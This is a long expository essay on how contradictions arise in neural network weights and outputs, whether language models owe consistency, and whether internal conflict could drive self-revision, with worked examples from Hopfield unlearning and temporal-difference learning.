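# Contradiction inside neural networks as a source of learning or instability

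## What a contradiction in a network's parameters can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing that contains contradictions. Biographies give different birthplaces for the same person, old articles name ministers who have since left office, and people argue for opposing views. Some of these contradictions persist in the trained network, and some researchers treat them as a cause of unstable answers. Others have proposed self-revision, a process in which conflicts among a model's own outputs or internal states could trigger changes that remove the contradictions and improve the model without new evidence from outside. Both views require an account of what conflicts with what, but a network contains no sentences to compare.

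A neural network turns input into output by multiplying and adding with numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets their values. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output was from the wanted one. In a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each slope shows whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. After enough of these steps, the network completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no file inside it holds that sentence. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without help from the prompt (the text a user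 supplies).

A weight of 0.37 is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a weight of −1.2. Someone must first translate the network's numbers into statements, and whether those statements contradict each other depends on the method of translation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss one common method, the probe. This is a small separate program that uses the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a sentence to estimate whether the network represents the sentence as true. The two had earlier tested probes that scored above 80 percent on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Anyone who trusted those probes would have attributed many contradictions to the network, while another probe on the same weights might have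 found far fewer. A claim that a model contradicts itself is therefore relative to the method used to interpret it.

### Four readings

**Gradient opposition** occurs when two training examples call for changes to the weights that cancel each other. Consider a network with one weight *w* and an output equal to *w*. Two training examples have the same input, but the first has the target 1 and the second has the target 0. If the loss is the squared error, their losses are (*w* − 1)² and *w*², with slopes 2(*w* − 1) and 2*w*. At *w* = 0.5 the slopes are −1 and +1, so the first example pushes the weight up as much as the second pushes it down. Training stalls there, with a loss of 0.25 on each example that further training can't remove. In large networks the opposition is a matter of degree, and it can occur even between examples that don't contradict each other, if fitting them requires different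 values of a shared weight.

**Stored patterns can interfere with each other** when a network keeps many associations in the same weights, so recalling one may also retrieve part of another. Suppose a layer stores each association as a key *k* (a pattern standing for the question) and a value *v* (a pattern standing for the answer), and adds the pairs together into one matrix, *W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ. Given *k*₁, the layer returns *v*₁(*k*₁·*k*₁) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*k*₁). If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the result is *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₂, which is the right answer plus 60% of the other one. For example, suppose the layer stores that Anna Berg was born in Oslo and Anna Borg in Turin. If their keys overlap, a question about either woman returns a blend of the two cities, even though both facts are true and compatible.

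**Intra-memory conflict** occurs when a network's weights support two statements about one subject that cannot both be true. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this conflict deliberately by further training four existing models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had a second biography, identical except for the university or the employer. A model trained this way has learned two ways to continue "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

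Whether two stored facts are incompatible depends on the kind of fact. Some people attend two universities, so the experiment works only because its design assumes that each person attended one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset for knowledge editing, which means changing a chosen fact in a trained model by making a small, targeted change to its weights. The dataset lists Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", while a web search returns thirteen professions. If a model outputs "actor" once and "producer" the next time, the two answers are compatible.

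**Inconsistent answers across related questions.** One can also look for contradictions in a network's outputs alone. An elicited belief is the answer or probability a model gives when asked about a statement in a fixed way. Answers are consistent if they can all be true together, and probabilities are consistent if they obey the rules of probability. A model that gives 70 percent to "it will rain in Lyon tomorrow" and 60 percent to "it will not rain in Lyon tomorrow" breaks these rules, because the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. A bettor who bought a ticket on each statement at those prices would pay 1.30 in total. Exactly one ticket would pay out 1, so the bettor would lose 0.30 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every sure loss of this kind if and only if it obeys the rules of probability, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns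 this theorem into a test for language models.

Philosophers call this kind of consistency "coherence," but that word is better kept for how well a model can predict each of its answers from the others. Accuracy is agreement with the facts. A model that gives 90 percent probability to "Lyon is the capital of France" and 10 percent to the negation is consistent, because the two add up to 100 percent, but it is inaccurate.

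### How the readings come apart

The four do not always occur together, so removing one does not necessarily remove the rest. For example, the one-weight network could have a second input, with its own weight, that is 0 for examples from one source and 1 for examples from the other. If training starts with the weights at 0.5 and 0, the two examples initially still push the first weight in opposite directions. But with weights of 1 and −1, the network fits both targets exactly and the loss is zero. The opposition is gone by the end of training because the network has learned which target goes with each source.

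Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a larger version of the same situation. The training text was an imaginary encyclopedia in which one third of the authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small network of an older type on 10,000 of these articles, and it reproduced the different types of author rather than averaging them. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent fitted an A-author, 33 percent fitted a B-author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth proposition. Two generated articles may therefore contradict each other, even though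 most of the articles are individually consistent with either A or B.

A model can also give consistent answers when its parameters hold conflicting facts. Pham and colleagues found that their models still settled on an answer about people with two biographies, but in the last layers some probability moved to competing answers. This did not happen in twin models trained without the second biographies. If the same university is the most likely answer however the question is phrased, a user who sees only that answer cannot tell a split of 55 to 45 from one of 99 to 1, and so cannot detect the conflict.

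A network can also give inconsistent answers without storing contradictory facts. Hase and colleagues trained a network of 83 million weights from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, and it memorised more than 90 percent of 100,000 facts. The text also contained sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences stating that other sentences were true or false. The network memorised many of these too, but apparently didn't learn what the connecting words mean, since the probabilities it gave to logically related sentences broke basic rules of probability. The researchers had deliberately added noise to the facts, so conflicting stored facts may explain some of the inconsistency. Even so, a model that has not learned what "not" means will give inconsistent answers about a subject on which it has stored only one fact.

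*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reaches the same result by a different route. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Weaker models sometimes gave answers that seemed to contradict each other, in the way that a stated probability of 60 percent clashes with refusing a bet at two to one. In some of these models, the answers still reflected a single degree of belief, which the model converted to different scales for different kinds of question.

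### Conflicts with the prompt, and chance

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common division of knowledge conflicts into three kinds: between two pieces of the prompt, between the prompt and parametric knowledge (context-memory conflict), and within parametric knowledge (intra-memory conflict). Researchers have studied context-memory conflict far more than intra-memory conflict. It arises, for example, when a model has learned that one person runs a company and a user pastes in an article that names another. That conflict disappears if the article is removed, but an intra-memory conflict stays in the weights whatever the prompt.

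The usual definitions of intra-memory conflict are a little loose. They describe a state of the weights (incompatible information about one subject) but identify it by a symptom (different answers to similar questions). As the cases above show, either can occur without the other, so the term is most useful when it refers only to the state of the weights.

Random sampling can also produce disagreement that is easy to mistake for conflict. A language model returns probabilities, and the software around it usually draws the next word at random in proportion to them. If a model gives Oslo 60 percent and Turin 40 percent, it will almost certainly name both cities when asked ten times. The weights are the same each time, and the spread may be just what the evidence supports, as when a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain. Pham and colleagues list the randomness of sampling among the causes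 of intra-memory conflict, which confuses sampling with conflict. It is better to compare the probabilities themselves, either for two phrasings of one question or for a statement and its negation. Even then, a wide spread may come from ignorance, because a model that never read where Anna Berg was born will also divide its probability among several cities. Pham and colleagues could tell ignorance from conflict because they had the twin models, but nobody has a twin of a commercial model trained on the same text without the contradictions.

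### Whether a language model owes consistency

If a model's answers really are inconsistent, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those norms do not apply to it. The norms at issue are coherence norms, which demand consistency. They prohibit believing both a statement and its negation, and they require a person's credences, or degrees of belief, in the two to add up to one.

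To apply the second norm to a language model one needs to say what its credences are, and Hofweber and colleagues have a proposal. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, as(*p*), and to all the ways of saying no, ds(*p*). Then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If a model gives 48 percent probability to yes, 12 percent to no and the rest to evasions, its credence in the claim is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. The formula doesn't force its credence in the negation to be 0.2. If that credence were 0.5, the model would break the norm that the two should sum to 1, assuming the norm applies. The method covers only what a model reveals when asked, so it would fail on a model that lies.

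The case against applying the norm is that making a pre-trained model consistent would make it worse at its task. Such a model is trained only to predict text, and the text comes from countless authors who disagree, so a model that reproduced their disagreement would be doing its task well. Hofweber and colleagues think people are in a different position because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, however mixed the evidence about it may be. Andreas goes further, arguing that there is no reason to expect a model of many incompatible authors to have, as a whole, a belief about any proposition, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs, each in its own context.

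Hofweber and colleagues accept the point for pre-trained models but reject it for many others. They argue that belief differs from other mental states because its standard is truth. Falsely believing that one is a head chef is a defect, for example, but imagining it is not. Truth is not the standard for a pre-trained model's internal states, which serve to help predict words, so a false picture of the world would be a good one if it improved those predictions. But companies usually train their models further, often by having people rate the answers and rewarding the model for truthfulness, among other things. They conclude that truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one must fail that standard.

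A similar argument applies to credences, or degrees of belief. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given to a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. James Joyce proved in 1998 that if a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that obeys them and has a lower total Brier score however the facts turn out. This is a reason to make a model's credences consistent if the aim is truth.

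The weak point is the claim that further training gives a model the aim of truth. Raters reward what they take to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they disagree with one another, in some ways like the many people who wrote the training text. The claim is also hard to test. When a commercial model gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be truthful or successfully imitating its training text, and the answers look the same either way. Hofweber and colleagues propose training on text of controlled consistency, and they cite the 83-million-weight model as a start because its probabilities appear to track the degree of inconsistency in its text. But Hase and colleagues report that the model did not respect the basic probability rules before or after editing. Neither description settles much, because nobody had tuned that model for truthfulness, so by Hofweber and colleagues'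 own argument the norm did not apply to it.

Whether a contradiction counts as a fault also depends on who is supposed to be consistent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, a demand for consistency would most naturally apply to the Assistant, and the weights could still support characters who disagree with it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, weigh several candidates for the owner of a belief, including the model, the persona and the model as it runs in a single conversation. If each conversation has its own beliefs, two conversations that disagree are like two people who disagree, and neither has contradicted itself. *Revealed Rationality* fixes one role, such as a weather forecaster, and tests only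 within it. Hase and colleagues consider the view that a language model is a kind of database with no beliefs of its own, in which case an inconsistency is the fault of the people who built it.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat consistency as one of the conditions for calling a model's internal state a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use by the model. On this view, inconsistency gives us less reason to talk about a model's beliefs, but it doesn't mean the model has broken a rule. All of these conditions come in degrees, which fits the measurements better than a sharp line between models that are bound by a norm of consistency and models that are exempt. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact consistency in the probabilities it decoded from models, but modest adjustments were generally enough to reach the nearest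 consistent set. In the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the single hidden number put the remaining answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Pre-trained models, which Hofweber and colleagues exempt, are also becoming more consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared such models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones follow the theorem more closely when they update their probabilities on new evidence in a prompt. This does not refute the exemption, which concerns what a model ought to do, but it suggests that training a model to predict many authors, each fairly consistent, already rewards a good deal of consistency.

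A model could become more consistent by keeping better track of what people say rather than what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth is not the only property that obeys the rules of logic and probability well enough to pass the usual tests. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify" can pass them too.

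## The argument that internal conflict could make a model revise itself

Several authors have suggested that a neural network could use its own contradictions to improve itself. Taken together, their suggestions form an argument with four premises:

1. **Conflict:** contradictory training data leave conflicts in a network's weights.
2. **Detection:** the model can find those conflicts.
3. **Direction:** what it finds shows which side of a conflict to change.
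4. **Benefit:** the change makes the model's outward behaviour better, and not just more uniform.

If all four premises hold, a model could correct some of its mistakes without new outside evidence. Most supporters defend one or two and assume the rest. The conflict premise has some support from Pham and colleagues, whose models kept traces of both conflicting biographies in their last layers, although the researchers had planted those contradictions on purpose. The other premises are harder to establish.

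### The precedent in psychology

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs, attitudes and actions don't fit together. He called this misfit cognitive dissonance and thought the discomfort drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. A smoker who learns that smoking is harmful can reduce the dissonance by quitting, but also by looking for articles that criticise the research.

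Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, turned the theory into a small neural network. A pair of units represents each attitude, belief or action, with one unit for the positive side and one for the negative. The network's consonance is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units (the numbers they currently hold) and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. If two attitudes support each other, the sum rises when they point the same way and falls when they point opposite ways. Dissonance is the negative of this sum, divided by the number of connections. The simulation repeatedly picks units at random and shifts their activations in the direction that raises consonance, until it levels off.

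In *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, Shultz and Lepper applied the model to a 1978 experiment. Participants who opposed a pardon for Richard Nixon wrote an essay in favour of one. Afterwards, those who had a free choice about writing it favoured the pardon more than those who had little choice. In the network, the attitude starts at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5, and the connection between them is 0.5 for high choice and 0.1 for low choice. Apart from a constant factor, the pair contributes the product of these three numbers to the network's consonance, which is −0.125 for high choice and −0.025 for low choice. The high-choice networks therefore start with more dissonance, and their attitudes moved further towards the essay, as the participants' had.

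The contradiction would also disappear if the essay changed to match the attitude. That doesn't happen in the simulation because Shultz and Lepper made the essay hard to change, so the same input changes the attitude fifty times as much as it changes the essay. This is sensible because the participants had already written the essay, but it means that the modellers' knowledge of the situation determines the direction of change, not the contradiction. The participants had also learned nothing new about Nixon, so their new attitudes fitted their behaviour better but had no more evidence behind them.

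The model reproduced results from the two main types of dissonance experiment, in several cases more closely than Festinger's theory did, and a new experiment confirmed its predictions about choices between unattractive options. But it does not model self-revision, because only the activations change while the connection weights stay fixed. Shultz and Lepper (2000), in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, also describe a case in which people left a contradiction unresolved. Students who wrote an essay for higher tuition fees, which they opposed, hardly changed their attitude if they had first affirmed a value that mattered to them. The simulation matched this result when Shultz and Lepper halved the initial activations and connections.

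Simon and Holyoak (2002) present networks of this kind as a revival of older consistency theories, which had failed to explain how people form attitudes and make decisions. They review experiments on complex legal cases in which people's judgments shifted until they fitted together, so that people reached a clear decision even though the evidence was ambiguous.

### Proposals for artificial networks

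In *Beyond Agent II*, Cui (2026) applies the idea of dissonance to language models and accepts the premises that conflict exists in them and can be detected. Cui argues that models inherit contradictions from conflicting training data, and that these contradictions form a "latent map of unresolved problems" in a field of knowledge. Cui therefore concludes that developers should use the contradictions instead of removing them with further training.

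Cui looks for signs of contradiction in a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Suppose someone asks a model in many different ways whether a disputed drug works, and records its hidden states. They might form one broad cloud if the model merely lacks information, but two separate clusters if it has learned two confident but incompatible answers. Cui proposes that stable clustering distinguishes real scientific controversy from random noise. A model that detected such a split would collect more data on the question and repeat the process. The paper's abstract describes this loop and a classification of conflicts, but no experiment.

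Two clusters can have other causes, however. In the network that Andreas trained on an imaginary encyclopedia, the internal states differed by type of author. That separation helped the network imitate each author and did not need to be fixed. Two meanings of one word might also produce two clusters.

Cui's loop would have the advantage of using new data to determine which side was right. But self-revision uses no new outside evidence, so the loop is not self-revision. It may also fail on the controversies that interest Cui most, because the published sources conflict and a search could return the same two answers.

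Tozzi (2026), in *Internally triggered retrospective learning in neural networks*, does report an experiment, a simulation of a network with 12 inputs and 8 internal units. Ordinary training changes the weights at every step. Tozzi's network instead keeps a record of which inputs and units have recently been active together, and changes its weights only when an internal signal crosses a threshold. A fixed formula predicts each internal state from the one before, mostly by taking 88 percent of it. The error ε is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual state. The weights change when

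ε > μ + 2.2σ,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of recent errors, provided that at least 7.5 seconds have passed since the last change. The update strengthens connections between inputs and units that were recently active together.

In 180 simulated seconds the network made 19 updates, mostly around moments when Tozzi disturbed or switched the input. The compulsory wait between updates capped the total at about 24, so the threshold explains only part of why updates were rare. Tozzi compared the network with versions that had fixed weights, continuous updates or randomly timed updates. The results show when and how the weights changed, but not whether the network got better at any task, so they don't test the premise that revision benefits the network.

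The trigger is a failure to predict the next internal state, usually because the input has changed, rather than a contradiction between two things the network has learned. The update rule then favours recent activity, even if the disturbance was only noise.

### Whether current networks can repair themselves

In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) argue that today's neural networks have no built-in way to notice inconsistency and are "fundamentally incapable" of repairing internal representations that conflict or become outdated. They say damage therefore accumulates, whereas a brain keeps reorganising its memories. They want new architectures that can maintain themselves. The paper is a position paper and contains no experiment.

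This argument is overstated. Researchers have trained classifiers that use a model's activations to recognise facts that contradict its knowledge. Hopfield networks, a type of memory network from the 1980s, can weaken their own false memories through a procedure called unlearning.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a model with 27 billion weights the tools to inspect, edit and test those weights, but blocked ordinary training. In one task they damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of a matrix with large random numbers, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the median and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33 percent,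 compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. The model also edited its own undamaged weights, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or failed to improve themselves.

Neither task involved contradictory facts. The model had graded answers to practice problems, so it could try an edit and check whether it got more answers right. Random numbers of that size also stand out, while a second birthplace for Anna Berg would probably not produce such an outlier. The experiments show that a model can repair itself when it has an outside standard of success, but the argument from internal conflict requires that it can do so without one.

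*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares revision by models and by people, and finds that a model's revision resembles generating a new answer. In formal theories of belief revision, people revise their beliefs when they receive information that conflicts with them. A request to reconsider contains no such information, so these results don't show what a model would do if confronted with a contradiction.

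### Which side to change

The main objection to the argument is that a contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong but not which one. Suppose a model's answers imply that Anna Berg was born in Oslo, that Oslo is in Norway, and that she was not born in Norway. Dropping any one of the three claims restores consistency, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop. Some formal theories of belief revision therefore add a ranking of how firmly a person holds each belief, and the person gives up the weakest first.

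Using probabilities instead of plain statements doesn't settle which claim is true. Joyce's theorem only gives a reason to make the probabilities consistent.

Ordinary training does settle on a side when new examples clash with what a network has learned. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies*, studied how. They trained networks on pairs of images in which the shapes on the right were larger than those on the left. One part of each network, the representation, turned an image into a single number. The other part, the relation, was an adjustable number θ that stood for the expected difference between the two images. Training reduced the loss

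(ΔZ − θ)²,

where ΔZ is the right image's number minus the left image's. An extra term stopped both quantities from shrinking to zero. A network could solve the task by measuring how large the shapes were and expecting an increase, or by measuring how small they were and expecting a decrease.

After 160 pairs, Barak and Loewenstein reversed the rule, so that the shapes got smaller from left to right. Accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero, then recovered over another 160 pairs. A network could recover either by changing the sign of θ to predict a decrease in size, or by keeping θ and changing the representation so that it measured smallness instead of size.

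What the networks changed depended on how much the shapes differed. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, networks mostly changed the relation when the difference was 0.2 and the representation when it was 0.8. The switch came at about 0.34, based on 100 networks for each value. Performance was the same either way.

A simplified network with a single weight *w* in its representation shows why. Here ΔZ = *w*α, where α is the size difference. A training step changes *w* in proportion to α, and ΔZ changes by α times that amount, so the representation adapts at a rate proportional to α². The rate for θ does not contain this factor. Whichever side adapts faster changes sign, and raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the representation adapt sixteen times faster relative to θ.

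So the speed of learning determined which side changed, with no evidence about which side was wrong. This did no harm in the experiment, because size and smallness are two ways of recording the same fact. It would matter more to the scientist in Barak and Loewenstein's example, who has always found type B particles to be larger than type A and now measures the opposite. For that scientist, doubting the measurement is very different from revising the theory. The networks also had new training examples that established the correct answers, which a model with two conflicting stored facts would lack.

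One way to resolve a contradiction is to keep the claim that fits best with the model's other beliefs. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson tried this with a method based on reflective equilibrium, the philosophical practice of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree. Another way is to keep the claim the model produces most often.

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that making a model more consistent should also make it more correct. This hypothesis, "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", assumes that most of the training text is correct. Making a model more consistent reinforces both true and false claims, but it should reinforce more true ones. The survey does not test the hypothesis.

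The argument works only if a model's more probable answers are usually right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent on 70 questions and 40 percent on the other 30. If it picks answers at random with these probabilities, it gets 54 right on average. If it always picks the more probable answer, it gets 70 right. But if the right answer is the more probable one on only 30 questions, the same change lowers the average score from 46 to 30.

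The survey's opening example is an unfavourable case. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, how many full stops are in the string `.!..!..!`. The correct answer is 5, but the model's five answers were 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Always giving the most common answer would have made it consistently wrong. A smaller model answered 3 four times and 5 once, so a majority vote would have discarded its only correct answer.

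Liang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to questions that the training text covers, and they argue that many critics tested models on puzzles outside it. If so, the failure to count full stops may not be evidence against the hypothesis. The limit is a weaker defence against contradictions inherited from the training text, because these arise on questions where the text gives conflicting answers. A body of text can be mostly correct and still repeat a popular misconception more often than its correction.

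## Two older systems that learn from their own inconsistency

Hopfield networks and temporal-difference learning both date from the 1980s, and in each, a form of internal disagreement can drive changes to the weights. Their mathematics is well understood, so they are a good place to look for two premises that proposals for language models mostly assume, that a conflict shows which side to change and that the change is an improvement.

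### False memories in a Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that can recall a whole stored pattern from part of it. The network has *N* units, each in state +1 or −1, and a pattern is one setting of all the units, like the black and white pixels of a small picture. To store a set of patterns, the network gives the connection between units *i* and *j* the weight

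wᵢⱼ = Σₛ xᵢˢxⱼˢ,

where xᵢˢ is the state of unit *i* in pattern *s*. This is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units that have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. No unit has a connection to itself.

Recall starts from a partial or noisy version of a pattern. The units then update one at a time in random order. Each one adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and switches to +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. These updates never raise the network's energy,

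E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

so the network eventually settles in a state where no unit changes. Apart from a constant factor, this energy is the dissonance in Shultz and Lepper's simulations.

Ideally the network would settle only in stored patterns, but the patterns disturb one another. If the network is in stored pattern *t*, the input to unit *i* is

(N − 1)xᵢᵗ + Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the sum of xᵢˢxⱼˢxⱼᵗ over all the other patterns *s* and all the other units *j*. The first term holds the unit in its correct state. The second is the crosstalk, which comes from overlaps between pattern *t* and the rest. For *n* random patterns its typical size is √((n − 1)(N − 1)). In a network with 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the first term has size 999 and the crosstalk is typically about 314, so it flips fewer than one unit in a thousand. With 200 patterns the crosstalk is typically about 446 and flips about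 twelve units. Those errors disturb other units, which may flip in turn.

In large networks this leads to a sudden collapse. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, put the limit at a load (the number of patterns per unit) of about 0.138. Above that load the network can retrieve none of its patterns. Overlap between the patterns is enough to cause this, as with Anna Berg and Anna Borg.

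Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) point out in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* that even below the limit, the network can settle in many states that match no single stored pattern. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) give an example of such a false memory in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*. Suppose half of the units stand for a name and half for a colour, and the network stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". White and black are exact opposites, and grey resembles both equally. The network can then settle in "Walter, grey", because Walter appears in two of the three memories, while white and black cancel and leave grey. If both Walters are the same person, the first two memories are an intra-memory conflict, and the network may settle on a colour that neither of them contains.

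### Unlearning

Hopfield and colleagues proposed a way to weaken false memories without a list of them:

1. Set every unit to +1 or −1 at random.
2. Let the network run until it settles in some state *f*.
3. Change every weight by −εxᵢᶠxⱼᶠ, where ε is a small number.
4. Start again from a new random state.

The third step applies the Hebbian rule with its sign reversed. With ε at 0.01, the value in their test, it undoes one hundredth of one act of learning. The step changes the energy of any state by ε(m² − N), where *m* is the number of units that agree with *f* minus the number that differ. In a network of 32 units, the energy of *f* rises by 9.92. The energy rises by 2.24 for a state that agrees with *f* in 24 units and falls by 0.32 for one that agrees in 16. Unlearning therefore acts mainly on the state the network has just reached and on states close to it.

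Low-energy states tend to attract the network from many random starting points, so unlearning most weakens the states that the network reaches most often. This makes the stored memories more equally easy to reach. It is less obvious why unlearning should hurt false memories more than real ones, and Hopfield and colleagues say that only a detailed analysis shows this. Marinari and colleagues explain that random starts lead to false memories more often than to strongly reinforced real ones. The procedure never tests whether *f* is real, so it also weakens a real memory whenever the network settles in one.

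Hopfield and colleagues tested unlearning on a network of 32 units storing five memories. Before unlearning, random starts ended in the easiest memory to reach about three times as often as in the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in false memories. Capping the weights did not produce the same improvement, presumably because a cap does not depend on which states the network reaches easily.

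This comes close to self-revision, because the network's own states determine the changes and no new data come in. But it does not resolve contradictions. Unlearning could weaken "Walter, grey", but it does not favour white over black. It tends to even out access to memories, so if anything it would leave the two equally easy to recall.

Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in the same issue of *Nature* that the brain does something similar in REM sleep, when people dream most vividly, and that dreaming removes unwanted associations. Hopfield and colleagues had developed their model independently. It shows that such a process could work, but not that brains use it. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* argues that the brain needs to weaken patterns it has stored too strongly, such as obsessions, rather than false memories.

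### Gains in capacity, and the danger of going on too long

Unlearning also lets a network store more patterns. *Eigenvector Dreaming* (2023) reports recall without errors up to a load of about 0.59. It measures how firmly the inputs hold each unit in its correct state, and recall is perfect when the minimum over all units and patterns is above zero. As unlearning continues, this minimum rises past zero, peaks and then becomes negative again. *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) combined unlearning with reinforcement of the real memories and raised the capacity to about 1, the theoretical maximum for networks whose connections have the same weight in both directions.

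Takeuchi and colleagues studied a variant in which the network doesn't need to settle. It subtracts the correlations between units that occur when random noise is too strong for the network to stay in any stored pattern. These correlations should reflect the false memories much more than the real ones. Their calculations and simulations suggest that subtracting the correlations suppresses false memories and improves recall.

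Hopfield and colleagues had warned that too much unlearning destroys the stored memories. Marinari and colleagues tested this in networks of 200 units, counting a pattern as retrieved if at most 2 percent of the units were wrong. Below the critical load, unlearning made no difference at first but eventually erased every pattern. Above it, the networks started with no retrievable patterns, gained some as unlearning continued, and then lost them. The best point to stop unlearning came later at higher loads.

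The experimenters could find the amount of unlearning at which recall peaked because they could test recall against the original patterns. A network that has only its weights cannot run this test, and the unlearning rule does not make it stop at the peak. Deciding how much to unlearn therefore requires outside knowledge.

Marinari and colleagues found that limiting the weights makes the point at which unlearning stops less critical. They kept every weight between −0.4 and 0.4, where one act of learning changes a weight by about 0.07. At high loads, networks with this limit keep a small number of the most recent patterns and lose the older ones, instead of collapsing. Unlearning raised that number from about 10 to about 30 in a network of 200 units. Too much unlearning still reduced performance, but the best amount was smaller than without the limit and varied little over a wide range of loads,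 so a designer could set it in advance. They also considered networks that alternate between learning and unlearning, which have the further advantage that each learning phase presents the original patterns again.

In all this work, better recall means a closer match to the stored patterns. If a stored pattern contains the wrong birthplace, successful unlearning helps the network recall that error.

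### Learning from the gap between two predictions

Temporal-difference learning trains a program to predict future reward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a series of situations, called states, and sometimes receives a reward. The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on if it keeps its current way of acting. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90 percent as much.

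Sutton (1988) gave these methods a theoretical basis and proved that they converge in special cases. Earlier programs, including Arthur Samuel's draughts player, had already used them. When the program moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where *V* is the program's current estimate of a state's value. The program adds a fraction of δ, set by the step size, to its estimate for *s*.

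Suppose a game passes through position A, then position B, and ends in a win worth 1. The estimated values of both positions start at 0, the discount is 1 and the step size is 0.5. In the first game, A and B have the same estimate, so A's does not change. The reward raises B's to 0.5. In the second game, the gap between the two estimates raises A's to 0.25, and the reward raises B's to 0.75. After many such games, both estimates approach the correct value of 1, although A never comes directly before a reward.

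The rule also determines which of two conflicting estimates should change. The earlier estimate moves towards the later one, which takes account of the reward just received and is made one step closer to the outcome. A model that gives two birthplaces for one person can't use temporal-difference learning's rule to choose between them, because neither comes later in this sense. The rewards are outside evidence, however, so the program learns solely from disagreement between its own estimates only in stretches without reward.

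### When correcting the gap makes it larger

In the game above, each position has its own estimate. Most tasks have too many states for that, so the program computes all its estimates from a smaller set of shared weights. Changing the estimate for one state then changes others, possibly including the one that served as the target.

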